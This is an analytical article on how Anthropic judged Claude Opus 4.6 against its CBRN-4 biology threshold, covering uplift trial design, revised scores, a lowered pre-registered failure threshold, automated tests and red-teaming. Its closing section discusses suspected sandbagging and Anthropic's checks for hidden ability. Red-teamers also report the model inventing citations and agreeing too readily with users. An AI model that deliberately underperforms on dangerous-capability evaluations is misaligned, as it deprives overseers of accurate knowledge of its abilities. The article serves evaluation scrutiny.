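# The biology uplift trial of Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's CBRN-4 decision

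## What the CBRN-4 threshold is and how a model is tested against it

The AI company Anthropic released the large language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Before the release, PhD-level experts in a trial used the model to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. They scored slightly lower than experts who had used the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, and made slightly more errors that would probably stop a protocol from working. Anthropic concluded in the model's *System Card* (2026), its report on capabilities and safety tests, that Opus 4.6 does not cross a threshold the company calls CBRN-4, but added that this was less clear than it would like.

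CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold belongs to a company policy, and the trial makes little sense without it.

### The policy and its tiers

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 as a voluntary promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the existing safeguards stop being enough. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a tier of safeguards, and the policy specifies which tier a model at each threshold would need. Since October 2024, the term ASL has referred only to safeguards, though people sometimes speak of "an ASL-3 model".

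Each tier has deployment measures against misuse by the model's users and security measures against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-2 is the baseline and includes training the model to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 adds several layers of defence against persistent attempts at misuse and protects the weights against most attackers less capable than a determined state. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under ASL-3.

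The policy has two thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. ASL-3 safeguards address this threat. A model reaches CBRN-4, which Anthropic added in March 2025, if it could substantially uplift weapons development in moderately resourced state programmes that already have expert teams. For example, it might design novel weapons, greatly speed up existing processes or remove technical barriers.

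The concern with CBRN-3 is that far more people could attempt an attack. CBRN-4 is about people who already know a great deal, so a model reaches it only if it adds something that a competent team lacks. A model that teaches beginners very well might not help a virologist at all, so tests for CBRN-4 need expert participants and much harder tasks.

In version 2.2, Anthropic expected a model past CBRN-4 to need ASL-4 safeguards but had not yet specified them. It also left state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company outside the scope of ASL-3 security, because further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Much of that confirmation comes from testing against CBRN-4. If testing wrongly places a model below the threshold, its defences will not have been designed to stop the actors who would gain most from stealing it.

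Anthropic's published case is in practice about biology, although CBRN also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic runs no chemical weapons evaluations of its own. It leaves nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and does not publish the results.

### Ruling a capability out

Nobody can directly test whether a state programme gets further with Claude than without it, so Anthropic uses proxies, which it sorts into rule-out and rule-in evaluations.

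Swimming one length of a pool is a rule-out test for whether someone could swim the English Channel. Failing shows that they couldn't, but passing shows almost nothing about whether they could, and the pool is then no longer a useful test for them. A rule-in test would be something like swimming for eight hours in cold open water, and even a good result would leave room for judgement about tides and weather.

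Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, which it uses to assess the ASL-3 threat, have both a rule-out and a rule-in threshold. A score below 50% rules the capability out, a score above 80% counts as a rule-in, and anything in between calls for more evidence. Anthropic stresses that crossing a rule-out threshold means only that the test can no longer exclude the capability, which does not amount to a rule-in. Even a rule-in score is not decisive alone, because Anthropic bases its final determination on all the evidence together.

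So a test is informative mainly when a model scores low on it. As models improve, more tests saturate, meaning that models score too high for the results to be useful, and the claim that a model falls short of the threshold has to rest on the remaining tests. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic described its automated CBRN-4 benchmarks as largely saturated. It relied mainly on uplift trials and on red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities and report their judgement.

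Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic must make an affirmative case that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed it. Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards because Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out the CBRN-3 capability, although it had not established that the model had it. For a model that already has ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic must confirm that the model is "sufficiently far away" from the next thresholds. This is a demanding standard, and Anthropic writes in the system card that its margin for future rule-outs is narrowing.

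### Uplift trials and the version of the model they used

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than a comparison group does without it. An uplift trial measures this directly by giving all participants the same task. One group has the model and the internet, and the control group has only the internet. Experts grade both groups' work against a rubric. Without the control group, high scores might only mean that the participants were skilled or the task was easy.

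The control group uses only the internet because, as Anthropic argues in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the fair comparison is with the most easily accessible alternative. Formally, Anthropic measures CBRN risk against the tools of 2023, the year of the first RSP, and an internet-only group is a practical stand-in for that baseline. The same essay describes earlier trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and had substantially fewer critical failures. Those trials addressed the danger from non-experts, while the virology protocol trial used the same general design with people who had doctorates.

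Participants in the trials of Opus 4.6 used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the public model's training to refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses, evaluators can't learn what it could have answered. Anthropic's policy therefore commits the company to assume that attackers may trick a model past its refusals or steal its weights, and to test versions without the safety training. These trials estimate what the model could do for someone who had defeated the refusal training. This is the right thing to measure for a capability threshold, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get.

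Training produces a series of snapshots of the model. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several of them, including the final one, and reported the highest score that any reached. Trials with people take too long to repeat across snapshots, so the company used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot for the uplift trials and the red-teaming. The results apply to the released model only if the two were about equally capable in the relevant biology. Anthropic compared their performance on automated evaluations and said this gave it confidence that their "risk-relevant capabilities" were comparable.

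This evidence is sensible but rather thin. The sentence that reports the comparison gives no scores. Anthropic also observed that some snapshots did better on CBRN tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. The bigger problem is the trial's main finding, that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to the experts than Opus 4.5 despite beating it across a suite of biology tasks. Differences in how Anthropic ran the two trials may explain some of that. But if a model can lead on other biology tests and lose that lead when people use it, a tie on automated tests is weak evidence of a tie in a trial. None of this shows that the released model was stronger than the snapshot. It could as easily have been weaker, in which case the trial overstated the danger.

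### What Anthropic says it does not know

Producing a virus takes more than a written protocol, including what biologists call tacit knowledge. Anthropic describes this as technical skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye how far a reaction has gone, together with the received wisdom that people in a laboratory pass on but don't write into the protocol. A model that improves written protocols changes little if tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, but if it is a minor one, scores on written protocols are a better guide to how much the model would help in practice.

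Anthropic says it remains uncertain which is true. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, though some thought people overstate it as a barrier. In 2024 the company ran a small pilot in a real laboratory, in which eight participants worked through basic protocols, some using a version of Claude and the others only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many suppose. A pilot with eight people and basic procedures is weak evidence either way, as the company acknowledged when it announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger study.

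A lack of hands-on skill probably protects less against the expert state teams considered under CBRN-4 than against the novices considered under CBRN-3. A novice has no bench skills, while a state programme has people who have spent years at a bench, though perhaps not with the particular agent in question. Help with the written plan would therefore probably matter more for the state programme. This is an inference from the threat model, and the eight-person pilot, which used basic protocols, does not test it.

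Trial results are also hard to convert into real-world risk. If a trial finds that experts with a model make a third fewer serious errors, that doesn't establish how much more likely a working weapon becomes. Anthropic writes that it is not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. It admits that it has a limited understanding of the threat actors, the capabilities that matter to them and how those capabilities map to real risk, partly because it has no access to restricted information. Governments know more about the aims of weapons programmes and what holds them back.

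This last admission is the most serious. Anthropic's criteria in version 2.2 include a "compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, meaning the combinations of actors, pathways and bottlenecks through which harm could occur. In the system card, Anthropic calls its work on the ASL-4 threat models preliminary and open to revision. More participants or better graders would make the trial's results more precise but would not resolve the doubt about whether the task represents the right danger.

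### Version 3.0 and the new thresholds

Less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had judged the model. The new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February and is a complete rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed under the original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Its stated reason is that if one careful developer paused, the least careful developers could set the pace.

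The new arrangement centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's publicly deployed models and weighs capabilities together with safeguards to assess the overall level of risk, whereas a system card comes with each model and concentrates on what that model can do. Anthropic still uses the term ASL for the safeguards it already maintains. For future models, it dropped fixed lists of controls for each level, which it had found too rigid, and instead asks what argument for safety a developer should be able to make.

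Version 3.0 also replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It uses only descriptive names for them, but Anthropic later began calling them CB-1 and CB-2 for short.

CB-1, "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", keeps most of the old CBRN-3 wording. It covers systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

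CB-2, "novel chemical/biological weapons production", covers systems that can significantly help threat actors do the same with weapons whose potential damages are "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". One example of such threat actors is "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

CB-2, the successor to CBRN-4, drops radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer requires the actor to be a state. More important, it requires the weapon to be novel and worse than a pandemic, whereas novel design was only one of the ways a model could cross CBRN-4. A model that greatly accelerated a state's work on a known agent would have crossed CBRN-4, but it would not cross CB-2 unless the weapon also met those two conditions. Experts in the virology trial were asked to reconstruct a virus, so the trial gives fairly direct evidence about the technical barriers in CBRN-4 and only indirect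 evidence about CB-2.

The consequences of crossing the threshold also changed. Version 2.2 pointed to an ASL-4 standard that had not been written. Anthropic now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It also thinks such models call for stronger security, and includes this in its recommendations to the industry.

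Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, applied both categories to Opus 4.6. The company rated the overall risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons slightly higher, as low "with substantial uncertainty", even though it judged that the model could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors in this category.

The definition changed again three months later. Since version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, CB-2 has depended on whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now stands in the way of novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps this wording, describes a model that would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes take a weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred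 world-leading specialists, as it would otherwise have to. The required level of damage fell from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification. The revision makes the threshold easier to picture, but it also requires a comparison with the best few hundred people in the field, whereas the participants in the Opus 4.6 protocol trial were PhD-level experts writing a plan to rebuild a virus.

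## The virology protocol trial

In the trial behind the CBRN-4 decision, biologists with doctorates had to write a complete step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is hard to make. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the task and the rubric. Anthropic regards the task as representative of the highly specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents.

The Opus 4.6 system card describes the trial briefly. Two months later, Anthropic gave many of the missing details in the system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The participants had no expertise in biological weapons or biodefence. The virus was known, and the scientific literature already contained a protocol for it. Each participant had 16 hours. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

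Each protocol received a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better, and a count of its critical failures. The trial assessed only written protocols, and Anthropic stresses that even experts would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

### Scores and critical failures

The Opus 4.6 card compares three models, each from a separate trial. The participant numbers come from the Mythos Preview card.

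| Model | Days allowed | Participants with the model | Mean score | Mean critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | not stated | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 10 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 10 | 0.52 | 6.6 |

Based on these figures, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "slightly less helpful to participants" than its predecessor. Elsewhere in the same card, it wrote that groups with the model had "significantly fewer critical failures". Both statements can be true if the second compares people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

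The second comparison, with the control group, matters more for a trial of uplift, but Anthropic's written account doesn't state that group's mean score or mean number of failures. In the later card, Anthropic lists an internet-only group of six people alongside the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups, which is probably the control group from the Opus 4.6 trial. An unofficial wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives that group a mean of 11.6 critical failures. This figure is uncertain, since the same page gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic gives 6.6. If it is about right, experts with Opus 4.6 made about 40% fewer critical failures than experts without it. The case for a rule-out would then have to be that the experts' protocols would still have failed despite the model's help.

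### Whether Opus 4.6 helped less than Opus 4.5

As a description of the averages, "slightly less helpful" is correct. As a claim about the models it is weak, for two reasons.

The groups also had different numbers of days to work. On both measures, the two-day group did worst, the three-day group came in the middle and the four-day group did best. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results. The later detail that participants all worked for 16 hours weakens the case for time as an explanation, because the groups then differed only in how many days they spread those hours over. But spreading work out can still help, for instance by giving people a night to notice a mistake, and Anthropic had earlier attributed a control group's stronger performance to the extra days.

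The groups were also small, with ten participants each. Anthropic gives no standard deviations in the text, but its later card contains enough information to calculate a minimum. The ten Opus 4.6 protocols averaged 6.6 failures, and the best had 2, so their standard deviation must be at least 1.6, however tightly the other nine cluster. The standard error of the mean is then at least 0.5. Even if all ten Opus 4.5 participants had the same number of failures, which is very unlikely, a difference of 1.0 between the group means would not be significant at the usual 5% level on a standard t-test.

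A more realistic spread makes the difference between the models more uncertain. If both groups had that minimum standard deviation of 1.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 fewer failures with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 to about 2.5 more. The newer model could therefore be a little better, about the same or noticeably worse. Anthropic found no significant difference between the two models in its separate creative biology trial either.

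This weakens the reading that progress in dangerous biology had stalled or gone backwards between November 2025 and February 2026. It weakens the case for ruling out CBRN-4 much less, because that case depends on how far the protocols fell short of working, not on which of the two models did better.

### The changed figures for Opus 4.5

In the Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, Anthropic reported a mean score of 0.668 and a mean of 5.8 critical failures for that model. The Opus 4.6 card lists the same model's results as 0.61 and 5.6.

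Rounding can't explain the change in the Opus 4.5 figures. The Opus 4 figures changed only by rounding, from 0.498 to 0.50 and from 8.36 to 8.4, so the cause seems to have affected only the Opus 4.5 trial. It is also odd that the score fell and the failure count fell slightly too, since a lower score normally comes with more failures.

Anthropic gives no explanation for this. The changelog of the Opus 4.6 card doesn't list it, though the changelog runs to 6 March 2026 and includes corrections as small as a tenth of a percentage point on other benchmarks. Anthropic might have regraded the protocols, revised the rubric or excluded a participant, but nothing it has published makes one of these more likely than the others. The Mythos Preview card repeats the 5.6 figure.

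Participants using Opus 4.6 scored 15% lower than those using Opus 4.5 under the revised score, compared with 22% lower under the original. The smaller drop makes the word "slightly" easier to defend, but the change is not large enough to alter the decision on Opus 4.6.

### Why raw scores do not compare

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic accounted for differences between trials by dividing each group's mean score by its control group's mean. The ratios below are Anthropic's. Dividing each mean score by its ratio gives the approximate control mean, which Anthropic did not report.

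| Model | Mean score | Uplift over control | Implied control mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32× | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82× | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97× | 0.34 |

The averages in the last column, for people who had no model, range from 0.27 to 0.34. This spread of 0.07 comes from differences in participants, time allowed and perhaps grading. It is nearly as large as the 0.09 difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the later card.

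The adjustment makes a real difference to the story. Going by raw scores, Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4 by about a third. Going by uplift, it beat Opus 4 by about 8%, because its control group had also done better. And if the revised score of 0.61 is right while the control mean stayed at 0.34, the uplift for Opus 4.5 falls to 1.80×, marginally below that of Opus 4. (If Anthropic regraded the control group too, the ratio may not have moved at all.)

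Anthropic published no such ratio for Opus 4.6 in the text. A score of 0.52 would be an uplift of about 1.5× if the control group scored as high as the one for Opus 4.5, and about 1.9× if it scored as low as the one for Opus 4. The published scores therefore don't show whether Opus 4.6 gave its users less uplift than Opus 4 or slightly more.

Ratios are the better measure here because they compare people who worked under the same conditions. However, they vary widely when the control group is small, and this one had six people. Also, no group can double a control mean above 0.5, since the scale ends at 1.

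### The moved threshold

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had pre-registered two results, either of which it would treat as an important signal of increasing capability. One was an uplift of more than 2× on the mean score. The other was a mean of fewer than 4.5 critical failures (25% of the 18) in the group with the model.

Opus 4.5 came very close to the first threshold, double the control mean. Its users averaged 0.668, or 1.97 times the control mean, and would have needed about 0.68. It was further from the threshold for failures, at 5.8.

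For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, or 10% of the 18. Anthropic said that, after further analysis and consultation with experts, it considered the lower number more representative of the bottlenecks people meet when they try to carry out a complex protocol physically. It did not mention the 2× criterion.

Fewer failures are more worrying, so lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 makes it easier for Anthropic to rule the capability out. The change did not decide this case, because Opus 4.6's 6.6 failures were above both thresholds. But it made the result look more comfortable by widening the margin from 2.1 failures to 4.8. With ten participants, the smaller margin leaves some doubt. If individual counts had a standard deviation of about 3, a 95% interval around 6.6 would just reach the old threshold.

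Opus 4.6 may have met the dropped criterion of 2× uplift, which would have been enough on its own under the original rule. It would have exceeded 2× if its control group had averaged below 0.26, which is plausible given that the control group for Opus 4 averaged about 0.27. Anthropic's summary reports "slightly lower uplift scores" than for Opus 4.5. If that refers to the ratio rather than the raw score, Opus 4.6 stayed under 2×, but the wording could mean either.

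There is a fair case for the change. Anthropic had warned in November that both criteria were "highly conservative" and that it might revise them as it learned more. A protocol with four fatal errors still doesn't work. Rough arithmetic also supports the new number. Suppose a participant is equally likely to fail on each of the 18 points, independently of the others. A group averaging 4.5 failures would then produce a protocol with no failures about once in 180 attempts, while a group averaging 1.8 would do so about once in seven. Participants differ in skill and errors tend to cluster, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates. But they suggest that the new threshold is roughly where working protocols would start to appear.

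A threshold of 1.8 is also flawed as a warning. Anthropic described the old threshold as a signal of growing capability, meant to be noticed before the danger arrived, but by the time results reached 1.8, some participants would probably already be succeeding.

A more general objection is that changing a pre-registered threshold between models defeats the purpose of pre-registration, which is to prevent anyone from adjusting the criteria after seeing uncomfortable results. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose 1.8 before or after it had the Opus 4.6 results. It gives a plausible reason for the new failure threshold, but none for leaving out the criterion that Opus 4.5 had missed by about a hundredth of a point.

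The remaining test is slightly strange. CBRN-4 is defined by substantial uplift, and the trial has a control group to measure uplift, but the only criterion left doesn't use the control group.

### What "non-viable" means

Anthropic based its conclusion on the finding that people using Opus 4.6 still made critical errors "that yielded non-viable protocols". Under the rubric, a single critical failure would probably make a protocol non-viable. The average of 6.6 critical failures is far above zero, and is the strongest part of the evidence for ruling out CBRN-4.

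But the average describes a typical participant, and a weapons programme would not rely on its typical participant. The best protocol written with Opus 4.6 had only 2 critical failures, a figure Anthropic published in April, after the decision. A state programme could have several people write protocols and combine the best parts of each. In the trial, each protocol was judged separately, and participants could not test steps in a lab and correct the ones that failed.

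How much this matters depends on what kind of errors remain. Two mistakes that a competent virologist would spot on a first reading are barely an obstacle, but two that show up only after months of failed work, with no sign of the cause, may stop a programme altogether. The rubric counts both kinds equally, and Anthropic has not published which errors were common, presumably because such a list would help people trying to make biological weapons.

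The participants also differ from the people CBRN-4 is about. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic described the threshold as raising a second-tier state weapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. Biologists without weapons experience are a reasonable stand-in for new recruits to such a programme but a poor one for its senior staff, who might catch more of the model's errors but might also need the model less. The trial was not designed to show whether a protocol that is non-viable as written would be quite useful to a team because they could repair it, or worth very little because they already knew most of what was in it.

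### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic ran the trial again for Claude Mythos Preview. This comparison is cleaner because the twelve people who used the new model had the same 16 hours over three days as the ten who had used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group produced better protocols on average than the Opus 4.6 group and significantly better ones than the internet-only group.

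Mythos Preview's mean of 4.3 is below 4.5, so it would have set off the signal under the rule that Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5, but it did not under the line of 1.8. This change had made no difference to the failure result for Opus 4.6, but it did make one in the next run that Anthropic reported, two months later.

The practical consequences were probably small, because the policy had since changed. Anthropic now classes this trial under known biological weapons, the subject of CB-1, because the virus and its protocol are already published. It is unsure whether Mythos Preview reaches CB-1 but applies strong safeguards anyway, including automated filters that screen the model's conversations in real time. It is not clear that crossing the old threshold would have added to these safeguards. Still, by April a trial that had been important in deciding whether Opus 4.6 could help a state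 programme had become evidence about a lower threshold.

The average protocol improved, but the best one written with Mythos Preview had 2 critical failures, the same as the best written with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two participants had at least 4 failures.

Anthropic also ran the model on the task without a human participant but with an expanded set of tools. Five such runs averaged 4.0 failures (range 3 to 5) and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who had used the same model. Although the sample is small, these results suggest that a biologist with a doctorate, working for 16 hours, added little to what the model could write without one.

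Anthropic used a different trial to test for help with novel weapons. Ten biologists with doctorates had access to Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to produce a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. Anthropic describes no internet-only group for this trial. The criterion was a single plan that graders judged substantially improved by the model, credibly executable, and distinguishable from what earlier models had produced. This addresses the complaint about averages, because one participant's plan would have been enough. No plan met the criterion. Even the best had technical gaps, and graders saw the model build on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

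Anthropic does not run such trials for every model. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, dated 17 February 2026, it reported what it called a preliminary assessment, which used automated tests and took Opus 4.6 as the reference point. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic stated that it may omit expensive investigations such as uplift trials for a model that does not push the frontier of capability, because they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is a sensible use of expert time, but it means that Anthropic relies on automated tests to decide which models get a trial.

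## The other tests, the decision and its critics

Opus 4.6 matched or beat Opus 4.5 on most automated biology tests. That makes its weaker result in the protocol trial harder to interpret, and the mismatch became one of the main complaints about Anthropic's decision.

### Automated tests

The table gives the scores Anthropic reported, including any for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller and slightly older model.

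| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.397 | 0.477 | 0.483 | experts 0.221 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.488 | 0.524 | 0.603 | biology PhDs 0.14, on a subset |
| Computational biology, lower bounds crossed | not stated | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | set by outside partners |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.89 | 0.845 | 0.79 | rule-in above 0.8 |
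| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.88 | 0.912 | 0.90 | rule-in above 0.8 |

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote the virology questions. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct answer and no wrong ones. Experts averaged 22.1%. Opus 4.6 scored more than twice that, but less than one percentage point higher than Opus 4.5.

SecureBio's creative biology questions cover unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, as a stand-in for the knowledge needed to make novel weapons. Opus 4.6 improved by about eight points, which Anthropic calls substantial. Anthropic also calls the questions weak proxies and says it is unclear what score should count as a pass. It mentions a "frog-boiling effect", in which models that are each only somewhat better than the last can pass an important point without anyone noticing. For these reasons, Anthropic does not treat the test as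 strong evidence for ruling anything out.

The clearest jump came on six short computational biology tasks, which Anthropic developed with the company Faculty. They require analysis and design work on pathogens, using specialist software and large databases. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to cross the lower, rule-out bound on all six. Opus 4.5 had crossed it on three, the same three as earlier models. Opus 4.6 also beat the human expert baseline on BioMysteryBench, a set of benign computational biology problems. After these results, hardly any automated test could still distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model past the CBRN-4 threshold.

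The long-form virology tasks, which relate to the lower, ASL-3 threat, are the exception to the upward trend. Each score is the best of five attempts. Opus 4.6 roughly matched Opus 4.5 on the second task but scored about five points lower on the first. Anthropic wrote in November that Opus 4.5 had outperformed Sonnet 4.5 on both tasks, but by its own figures Opus 4.5 also scored about five points lower on the first, at 0.845 against Sonnet 4.5's 0.89. These drops could easily be noise, since best-of-five scores fluctuate and all three are close to the rule-in line, but they are still odd for models that were improving at almost everything else.

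Only one ASL-3 test still gave a reassuring result. It measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble properly and get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The models Anthropic tested could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both.

### The creative biology trial

Anthropic ran a second uplift trial to find out whether the model could raise a good molecular biologist to the level of a world-class one. The 20 participants, who all had doctorates in molecular biology, had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Some used the model with web search, and the others had only the internet. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports independently.

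The group with the model scored about twice as high as the control group and wrote more of the high-scoring reports, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although with so few participants only a large difference would have shown up.

Before the trial, Anthropic had registered a threshold that required both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded, so the doubling alone could not meet it. In the protocol trial, Anthropic had once treated an uplift of more than 2× as an important signal in its own right, but it later dropped that criterion. Requiring a success is reasonable when the worry is a working novel weapon. However, it also means that a model could make experts much better at this kind of work,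 perhaps several times better, and stay under the threshold as long as none of them fully succeeded.

### Red-teaming

More than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers tested the model on every stage from the first idea for an agent to its release. They generally found it a useful "force multiplier" for speed and breadth because it summarised literature well and produced many ideas quickly, but it did not consistently offer insights beyond the published science. They also reported that it invented citations, agreed too much with the user and judged poorly which ideas were worth pursuing. The model presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

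This was more reassuring than the equivalent test of Opus 4.5, when a single expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with the model. That expert judged some of its ideas for enhanced biological threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign and promised further testing. The larger panel for Opus 4.6 is better evidence than one person's impression. But different people asked the two models different questions, so the results don't show that Opus 4.6 was less inventive.

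Anthropic used the panel's findings and a quantitative risk model to estimate that the uplift stayed below the ASL-4 threshold. It added that Claude Opus 4.6 "may reduce certain tacit-knowledge barriers" and help speed up research. The point about tacit knowledge deserves more attention than it got, because the need for such knowledge is one of the main reasons to think a good written protocol is not enough.

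The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had one week with Opus 4.6. Together with other parts of the government, it assessed whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and actionable ideas to biology experts "in a national security context". Anthropic published no findings from this test, so the public knows less about it than about any of the others. There may be good security reasons for that, but Anthropic might have learned more about the threat from this test than from any other, because government testers are the people most likely to have the restricted information about weapons programmes that Anthropic says it lacks.

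### How Anthropic reached the decision

Three internal teams ran the evaluations: one for biology, one for cyber and a new one called Takeoff Intel. They summarised their findings in a Capabilities Report, which the company's Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviewed and criticised. The report and the criticism then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results, but the officer and Amodei made the decision.

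In its short published summary of the CBRN-4 reasoning, Anthropic cites the model's better scores across a suite of biology tasks and the result of the protocol trial, and concludes that the model does not cross the threshold. Only the protocol trial supports that conclusion, since the better scores on the other tasks suggest, if anything, that the model is closer to the threshold. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic also relies on the creative biology trial and the red-teaming, but the summary mentions neither.

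Anthropic had already raised both caveats, the "less clear" rule-out and the limited knowledge of threat actors, in almost the same sentences about Opus 4.5 in November. Those sentences included the prediction that a clear rule-out might soon be difficult or impossible.

Anthropic did change how it described the distance to the threshold. In November, it judged that current models were "significantly far away" from CBRN-4. In February, it judged only that they were "short of" it. The difference matters because the policy required a model to be "sufficiently far away", and a model can be short of the threshold but very close to it. Anthropic did not explain the new wording. The November phrase was hard to reconcile with the admission that the CBRN-4 rule-out was unclear, so the change may be more a correction than a sign of rapid progress.

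Anthropic was more cautious when it had a similar doubt about another threshold, AI R&D-4, which covers models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. It judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold but, because it was uncertain, also prepared the kind of risk report that crossing it would have required. It took no comparable step for CBRN-4, though it promised to invest more in threat models, tests and safeguards. This is probably partly because Anthropic knew what a report on AI R&D-4 should contain but had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards for biology.

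### Why the dangerous tests stayed flat

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who examines major model releases in detail, began a long review with *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). He thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that the system for making such decisions had broken down and Anthropic was now proceeding on "vibes". He also stressed that Anthropic's competitors do worse.

Mowshowitz was suspicious of the biology results in particular. Opus 4.6 had improved on harmless biology and on general usefulness, so he expected it to improve on the dangerous tests too. If it hadn't, it was presumably holding back in some way, which he counted as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

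His division of the tests into harmless and dangerous is questionable. He counted the Faculty tasks as harmless, but they involve analysing and engineering pathogens, and the model's scores on them rose sharply. The difference between the model and Opus 4.5 in the protocol trial is small enough to be chance. The remaining support for his argument comes from the virology questions, where scores were level, and the long-form tasks, where one score fell. The pattern he describes, in which harmless skills improved and dangerous ones did not, is therefore weaker than he suggests, but some of it remains.

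Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations. The sample covered two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign that the model was considering any of these. A researcher then checked every transcript with a nonzero sandbagging score or a general concern score of at least 3 out of 10.

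In a second check, Anthropic looked for tasks on which later snapshots did clearly worse than earlier ones, as might happen if a model learned during training to hide an ability. It found eight such tasks among about 200, five of them in the CBRN category. On three of those five, the later snapshots refused more often, and the helpful-only version scored well. On the other two, refusals were rare and Anthropic could not fully explain the drop, though a "cursory investigation" suggested harmless variation in behaviour.

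Anthropic also tried suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and of refusing, to see whether hidden ability would emerge. Scores on two sets of ordinary laboratory biology questions did not change significantly. Those questions are not among the dangerous-capability tests, so this is only indirect evidence.

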